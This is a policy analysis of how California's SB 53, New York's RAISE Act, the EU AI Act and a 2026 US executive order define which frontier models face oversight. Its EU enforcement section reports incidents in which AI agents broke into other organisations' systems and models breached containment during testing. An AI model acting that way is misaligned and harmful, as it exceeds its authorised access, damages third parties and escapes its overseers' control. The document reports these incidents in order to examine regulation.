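After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) examined that July had no board. It let one elected official, the Attorney General, redefine by regulation which "large developers" the law covered, every year from 2027. Wiener said the experts had recommended an adjustable scope.

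The Attorney General's power had a limit that resembled the old cost floor. The Attorney General could not add poorer developers, or developers well behind the leading edge, even after concluding that they might create a substantial catastrophic risk. Instead, the Attorney General would have to promptly send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new statute.

The Legislature removed even the Attorney General's authority over the definitions and told the Department of Technology to make recommendations instead, according to Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of the final law, *California's SB 53*. Wiener had first placed the Frontier Model Division in that department, and SB 1047 had expressly made the Board independent of the department. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

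The law uses three definitions, and the department must review each of them:

- A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

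The revenue test lets a company easily predict whether it will face the heaviest duties, because it knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run. But unlike SB 1047's cost floor, the test ignores how much the company spends on training. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent half of it on one training run before selling anything would have been fully covered by SB 1047. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

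The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and further ones every year after that. It must adopt a federal definition where one exists and fits the law's purposes, and it must hear from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can use to determine as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law covers them. These are all good criteria for any body that sets a reporting threshold, and SB 1047 had nothing like the three preferences about simplicity, verification and early notice.

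The department held a public consultation in 2026, with information sessions and an online form that accepted comments until the end of May. It told respondents that it might publish their answers under their names and asked them not to include confidential information. This makes the process open, but the department is unlikely to learn from the form what companies plan to train next. Incident reports and summaries of companies' internal risk assessments go to the state's emergency services instead.

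The recommendations take effect only if the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change the department recommends at the end of 2026 would normally apply from January 2028 at the earliest. If the compute used in leading training runs keeps growing four- to five-fold a year, the largest runs will by then be more than four times the size of those the department considered. The benefit of this slower process is that no appointed body can exempt a company or add one without a public vote in the Legislature.

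The delay also matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 dropped all the duties that the earlier bill imposed before training. Developers publish a report when they release a model, but they do not have to tell the state that they are about to train one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing amendments with the legislature. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the spending test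 with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The act creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make regulations to implement the act, and from January 2028 it must report to the governor and the legislature, with any recommendations for updating the act. The statute sets the thresholds, so the office appears to have no power to change who is covered, although it might affect borderline cases if it makes rules about how to count compute.

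It has much more power over what covered companies must do. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers development, a large company working in the state will have to file before it trains. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners, and the company renews it every two years or when ownership changes, so it gives no warning of a particular training run. Large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials may therefore learn about a powerful model before the public can use it, but only after the company has trained it.

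The office can also impose "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". That wording may be broad enough to let the office demand notice of large training runs, which neither state's law now requires. The legislature would still decide which companies had to give notice.

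## The European Union, where experts can raise an alert and the Commission decides

Unlike California and New York, the European Union requires notice to the government about individual large training runs. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of member governments, wrote a compute threshold into the AI Act in 2024. They left exceptions and updates to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the rules for AI models through its AI Office. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the Commission.

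### From the threshold to the notice

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

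Because of the presumption, the developer of a large model has to show that it is not dangerous, and the Commission does not have to prove that it is. The compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model that would have met that definition in 2024 might fall well short of it in 2027.

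The European Commission's *Article 52*, the legal text as it stood in July 2026, sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the condition or will meet it. Lawmakers justified the early deadline by pointing to the planning that large runs need, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. If a developer fails to notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model anyway, it can designate the model.

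The duty has a gap for models used only inside a company. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that plans to release its model in Europe can hardly rely on this exclusion, because the notification rule is expressly forward-looking. But a company that trains a model only to speed up its own research could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission, even if the model is its most powerful.

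### A planned run of 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company plans a model with 167 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens and meant for release in the EU:

6 × (1.67 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

On 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the training takes about 29 days. The company cannot escape the threshold through the 30% tolerance in the Commission's guidelines, because an estimate 30% too low would still come to 1.4 × 10^25. Its calendar might look like this:

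| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company commits its chips and knows the run will cross the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 March | Training starts |
| 5 April | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| 20 April | Training ends |

Here the AI Office hears about the run at least a week before it starts. If the company commits its chips only on 15 March, the notice can arrive as late as 29 March, a week into training. The company is not allowed to wait until the run passes 10^25 operations and count two weeks from then, which would put the notice on 19 April, the day before training ends. But to prove that the company had waited too long, an official would need evidence of what it knew and when, such as a dated training plan or a contract for the chips.

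The company may believe that its model is an exception, perhaps because it is spending much of the compute on Europe's smaller languages and expects the model to trail the leaders in programming and science. Meta used about twice as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which supports that expectation. The company can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines require those arguments to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A promise to guard the model well would therefore probably not be enough.

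This is difficult because under Article 52 the developer presents its arguments with the notification, which in this example means in March, before the model exists. The company could send results from small trial runs and a forecast of the finished model's test scores. However, training methods have improved since 2024, so a run half the size of Meta's could produce a much better model. Unless the forecast is unusually well supported, the Commission has good reason to reject the argument, and the Act requires it to do so if the company has not made its case.

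The company can train throughout, because nothing in Article 52 requires it to wait for an answer, and the article sets no deadline for one. If the Commission rejects the company's argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk. As the article is worded, only developers whose models the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, so this company might have to go to court. If the Commission accepts the argument but the model turns out stronger than forecast, the Commission can still designate it later.

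### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- what kinds of input and output the model handles, for instance biological sequences;
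- its results on tests of capability, including how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access to the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight its criteria, and its only number is the figure for business users, so a developer below the threshold cannot tell from it whether the Commission will designate its model.

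Before training, the Commission could use only the first four criteria, and nobody has to send it plans for a run below 10^25 operations. So it will mostly designate models that already exist.

The Commission applies the criteria in the annex, and Article 52 also lets it specify and update them by delegated act, the same procedure it would use to change the threshold.

### How the Commission can change the threshold

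A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes to change or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law, when that law allows it. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" use such acts to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could put a capability test alongside the compute threshold. Dropping compute altogether would probably take a new law.

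Article 97 of the Act gives Parliament and the Council a veto. It works like this:

1. The Commission consults experts from each member state and adopts the act.
2. It notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
3. If either objects, the act does not take effect. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority of the member governments.
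4. If neither objects in time, the act takes effect. It can do so sooner if both say that they will not object.

Parliament and the Council cannot amend the act, but either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

Under this procedure, failing to object counts as consent. A divided or distracted European Parliament would let a new threshold through, and a member who misses the vote in effect helps the Commission. California's Board of Frontier Models, by contrast, could have kept the old threshold in place by failing to vote. The European procedure makes updates faster, and three to six months of scrutiny is short for a legislature. It also means that the Commission could raise the threshold tenfold, and release many developers from the Act's heaviest duties, without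 any elected body voting for it.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026, despite Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the threshold to 10^26. It may have had good reasons to wait during the first year of enforcement, because a higher threshold would have prevented the AI Office from learning early about mid-sized runs. But if the threshold stays at 10^25 as the leading models improve, more and more developers will be able to argue, correctly, that their models do not meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, and the AI Office will have to review all their arguments.

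### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act sets up the panel, and the Commission selects its members. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises the rules. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. At least 80% must come from EU countries or the associated countries in the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association. Each of these countries must have at least one member, and no country may have more than three. On the current panel, ten members come from elsewhere, including Canada, China and the United States.

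Members must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of AI developers. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, the implementing rules bar them from working for a developer, or having a contract with one, during their term. They publish declarations of interest and may not take instructions from anyone. Former employees of developers can serve, so the panel can include Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. This seems better than banning anyone with industry experience, because former staff know how companies plan training runs, although it cannot rule out old loyalties or hopes of a future job.

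The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 members, most of whom work at universities. The members include the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the reporting proposal by Kolt and colleagues. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel's expertise includes model evaluation, cyberattacks and measuring compute, so it could give competent advice on a reporting threshold. Its official tasks include advising on how to classify models.

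The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to include the developer's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. At least a simple majority of the members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel needs 31 votes. The drafters wanted a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for the developer.

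After receiving an alert and informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, and the assessment can lead to a designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* uses stronger wording, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a recital explains a law and is not binding, and Article 90 does not require the Commission to investigate, to reply by a certain date or to explain why it has done nothing.

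The panel also depends on the Commission for facts, because it cannot question developers itself. A third of its members (20 on a full panel) can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. Developers send pre-training reports to the Commission, and the Act gives the panel no automatic right to see them. If the AI Office does not share them, the panel can advise on the threshold in general but will rarely know enough to warn about a training run before it starts.

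### The first months of enforcement

The Commission invited applications for the panel on 16 June 2025 and appointed its members on 1 June 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models had to notify the Commission of large models from August 2025, when their duties under the Act began, but the panel that was supposed to advise on classifying those models did not exist for another ten months. The Commission has been able to enforce the developers' duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

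The Commission used the powers the same month. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed since.

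In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert or model designation under the AI Act by then. Developers' notices are not public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A full list would show which developers had notified or been caught, but not whether they had notified before training, which anyone judging the pre-training duty would need to know. Adding the date of each notice once the model is released would fill that gap with little burden on the companies.

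The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That law relies mainly on a count of users, which is easier to defend in court than a judgment based on the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

Enforcement has met two obstacles that have little to do with who advises the Commission. One is uncertainty about what the law covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A few days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times found that the Act generally exempts testing before release. If that reading prevails, the Commission could know about a training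 run in advance and still have little power over what the model does before it reaches the market.

The other obstacle is limited capacity. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer that understated the compute of the run in the example by half would put it exactly at the threshold. Only runs above the threshold must be reported, so the Commission would receive no notice to check.

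### Expertise, responsibility and speed

Supporters of an advisory committee can claim that it separates expertise from responsibility without slowing decisions. The EU's design does formally separate the two. If the Commission designates the wrong model or ignores a dangerous one, it alone is responsible, because the panel has no vote.

In practice the panel and the Commission work closely together. The panel has drafted questions for the Commission's requests, its members can carry out model evaluations, and it plans its work with the AI Office. This is probably the best way for the Commission to use 60 experts who have other jobs. But the Commission chooses the members, decides whether to reappoint them and controls their access to information, so a panel that wanted to criticise the Commission's handling of a model would be in a weak position. And because the Commission does not have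 to answer an alert, outsiders might never learn that it had overruled its experts. If it had to reply publicly within a few weeks, with trade secrets removed, it would be much easier to hold accountable.

The panel cannot delay the process, because crossing the threshold triggers a notice without a vote and the Commission can designate a model without an alert. This is an advantage over a binding committee, and it mattered during the ten months without a panel. But the Commission itself can still be slow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the panel met about such incidents in October, and by early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party, complained that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

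According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times blamed fears about competitiveness as well as shortages of staff and money. More expert advice would not settle those fears, because they are a matter of political judgment. They also show a drawback of letting a body with so many other responsibilities decide. When the Commission considers how hard to press an American developer, it also has to worry about Europe's economy and its relations with Washington. An independent regulator would face less of this pressure, but voters would have even less influence over it.

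The panel has not yet issued an alert. A majority of its 60 part-time members may take weeks to agree on one, which would be too slow for a training run that lasts 29 days. For a run that short, the experts' advice will matter most if they give it earlier, when the Commission sets the threshold.

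## The 2026 US order under which security agencies choose the models

Since June 2026, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has had more say than any other US official over which AI models deserve federal attention. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. President Trump gave the Director this role in Executive Order 14409, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The order covers models nearing release, not planned training runs, and developers can decline to take part.

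### Who decides

Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to do two jobs. They had to build a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of standard tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The order divides responsibility like this:

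| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tests and design the framework | The Treasury Secretary; the Defense Secretary (in the order, the Secretary of War), through the NSA Director; the Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA | The White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST, the standards institute |
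| Make the "determination" about covered frontier models | The NSA Director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials |

The wording leaves some doubt about what the Director determines. The departments must determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director. Read literally, the order has the Director set the threshold but does not say who applies it to each model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes the Director as judging individual models too, which is probably what happens in practice. The Director must consult the other officials but does not need their agreement. Raimondo had the same freedom under Executive Order 14110.

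The order contains no guidance on where to set the threshold. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" beyond tying the term to the secret tests.

### What a designation asks of a developer

A designation does not oblige a developer to do anything. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies as covered;
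- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help officials choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. Section 3 also says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

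An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. In May, Trump called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, after a call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Sacks welcomed the 30-day version because companies could comply without delaying their releases (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026).

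The shorter period also reduces the number of models that officials have to test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be reviewing about two models at any time with a 30-day period, and six with a 90-day one. But 30 days may be too short to find a model's risks, as the Congressional Research Service also warns.

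Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objects that only part of the scheme is voluntary. A company can refuse to hand over its model, but it "can't decline the label", and it cannot see or contest the test used to assign it. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that the NSA had designated its model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. This would matter little if the label only led to an invitation, but much more if customers or other agencies began to treat covered models as dangerous.

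### Why this is not a pre-training report

Suppose a developer trains a model from 1 February to 1 April 2027 and plans to give it to trusted partners on 15 May and to the public on 15 June. Under the order, the government would get access on 15 April at the earliest, two weeks after training ended. Officials would have received a pre-training report in January.

The developer could contact the government sooner, because the framework lets it ask about models still in development. In March, the NSA could test a saved copy of the half-trained model, but in January, before training began, it would have to guess from the size of the planned run and the performance of the company's earlier models. The order sets no earliest date for asking, so a cautious company could in effect file a voluntary pre-training report. But the company has to initiate the request, and it cannot look up the threshold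 to see whether asking is worthwhile.

Once a model exists, testing what it can do has advantages over measuring its compute. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls a capability benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than the approach of the 2023 order. That is right for decisions about release, but a benchmark cannot identify which training runs to report before they start.

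The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Executive Order 14110 had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

A threshold set at a fixed level of hacking skill will also cover more models over time. Defense One reports that OpenAI and other developers have already introduced models with similar abilities to Mythos. The Director will have to raise the threshold or accept a growing number of covered models. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders will not know which the Director has done.

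### A framework that nobody outside has read

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies that joined could still share their models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

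The secrecy had led to a lawsuit by then. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the case came amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption. The campaign group Protect Democracy criticised the scheme.

One detail that did become public is that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The White House told major developers this in August. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, one of the officials the NSA Director must consult, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

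The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw one that runs on its own computers. The NSA can still run its benchmark after release, but by then attackers have the models too.

Officials have said little about whether the programme is running. At an event in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He did not name any company that had joined or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's ordinary service to testing a model on classified networks.

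The remark matters because the NSA both uses AI models and judges them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the security agencies to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models. The New York Times reported that the NSA was trying out Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Developers are supposed to offer covered models to the government early, so an agency that wants every model has a reason to set the threshold low. No evidence has emerged that the Director has done this, but the secrecy would make it very hard to detect.

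### Has it become a licence?

OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order, and Anthropic called it an important step, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Companies could welcome the order so easily partly because the framework's terms did not exist yet. Others doubted that the framework would stay voluntary. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that secret benchmarks could turn into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

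The next five weeks gave the doubters evidence:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, which forced the company to withdraw public access to them.
- On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

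The administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. By the end of June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded that the order was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner makes the same argument at length in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now hold back a model in secret, without a statute or any way to challenge the decision in court. The administration could, for instance, give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

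These events are good evidence that the administration can delay a release, but weaker evidence about the NSA's designations. They all took place before the framework was finished, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export controls, not the order. Changing who designates models would not have prevented them. Still, any company deciding whether to volunteer its next model will remember what happened to Anthropic. As Liu (2026) points out in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the order carries no enforceable penalty, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill, or wants to sell to it, may not feel free to refuse.

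Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that without a settled process, the government would get access to models anyway, through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. The events of June look much like that, even though Trump had signed the order by then. An unpublished framework does little to solve the problem, since only insiders can tell whether officials follow it.

### One official, a secret test and outside assessors

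In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA Director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. No technical expert outside the process can catch mistakes. For example, if the benchmark overrates a model because the test tasks resemble its training data, the error could go unnoticed for years.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

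This would be a clear improvement with modest drawbacks, but it would not make the assessors fully independent. The laboratories rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could more easily correct a faulty test than resist a Director who wanted a lower threshold. A second assessor would also use up some of the 30 days, unless it checked the benchmark in advance instead of checking every model.

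The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attack methods or unfixed flaws, and publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that an opaque benchmark lets officials pick winners and losers, especially when those officials choose the trusted partners, but they think the threat is serious enough to justify accepting this.

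These arguments do not justify keeping everything else secret, and the government could publish more without giving attackers much help. The NSA could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. It could also publish the number of designations each year and a procedure for developers who disagree. The Federation would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would make the favouritism Conner fears easier to spot.

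### The civilian testers

The government also has a civilian centre inside NIST that tests AI models. Its job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, including tests for biological and chemical risks that the order's benchmark does not cover. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

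The centre has agreements with the main American developers for early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The centre therefore has relevant experience, but the order gives it a minor role. The departments must consult the head of NIST when they build the tests, but the NSA Director need not consult NIST about which models are covered.

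A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign theft and sabotage were real dangers. But he argued that published results help researchers everywhere and steer companies away from unsafe Chinese models, and he asked for the NSA and the centre to work together. The centre has not stopped publishing entirely, as NIST's website lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

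If the NSA kept the cyber tests and the civilian centre published what it safely could, outsiders would have at least some results to compare with the government's decisions. That would be most useful for American models, which the framework is meant to cover.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration then added something closer to a committee, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on 4 October, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks. By December Clayton was its chair, and its vice chairs were Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

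The Force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. When it started work in mid-October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, so they do not replace notice of a training run.

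It also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, but set no dates. At a meeting with the Force on 3 December they agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

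- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

It is easy to check whether the companies have hired auditors, as they promised, but they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord also includes no penalties for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that misled the public about its commitments, but it would have to use its ordinary powers and prove deception.

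The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and write safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects this to lead to an industry body that regulates its own members, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by that definition. Nguyen would add a national laboratory or research centre to represent the security agencies, and public-interest groups that could object publicly when the companies ignored them.

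Nothing made public so far gives the Force a say over which models are covered. The accord applies only to the companies that signed it, whatever models they train. Under the order, the NSA Director decides which models are covered, and Clayton is not among the officials the Director must consult.

Members of the Force could still influence the choice informally. The Defense Secretary is the NSA Director's superior, the Treasury Secretary helps lead the work on the tests, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. If they agreed that the threshold was too low, the Director would find them hard to ignore, and the public would probably never hear about it. The February report could propose a formal role for the Force or for another body, but creating one would require a new presidential order or a law.

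## The bills before Congress, and who would set their scope

Three proposals in Congress would give federal oversight of frontier models a basis in statute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do it:

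| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

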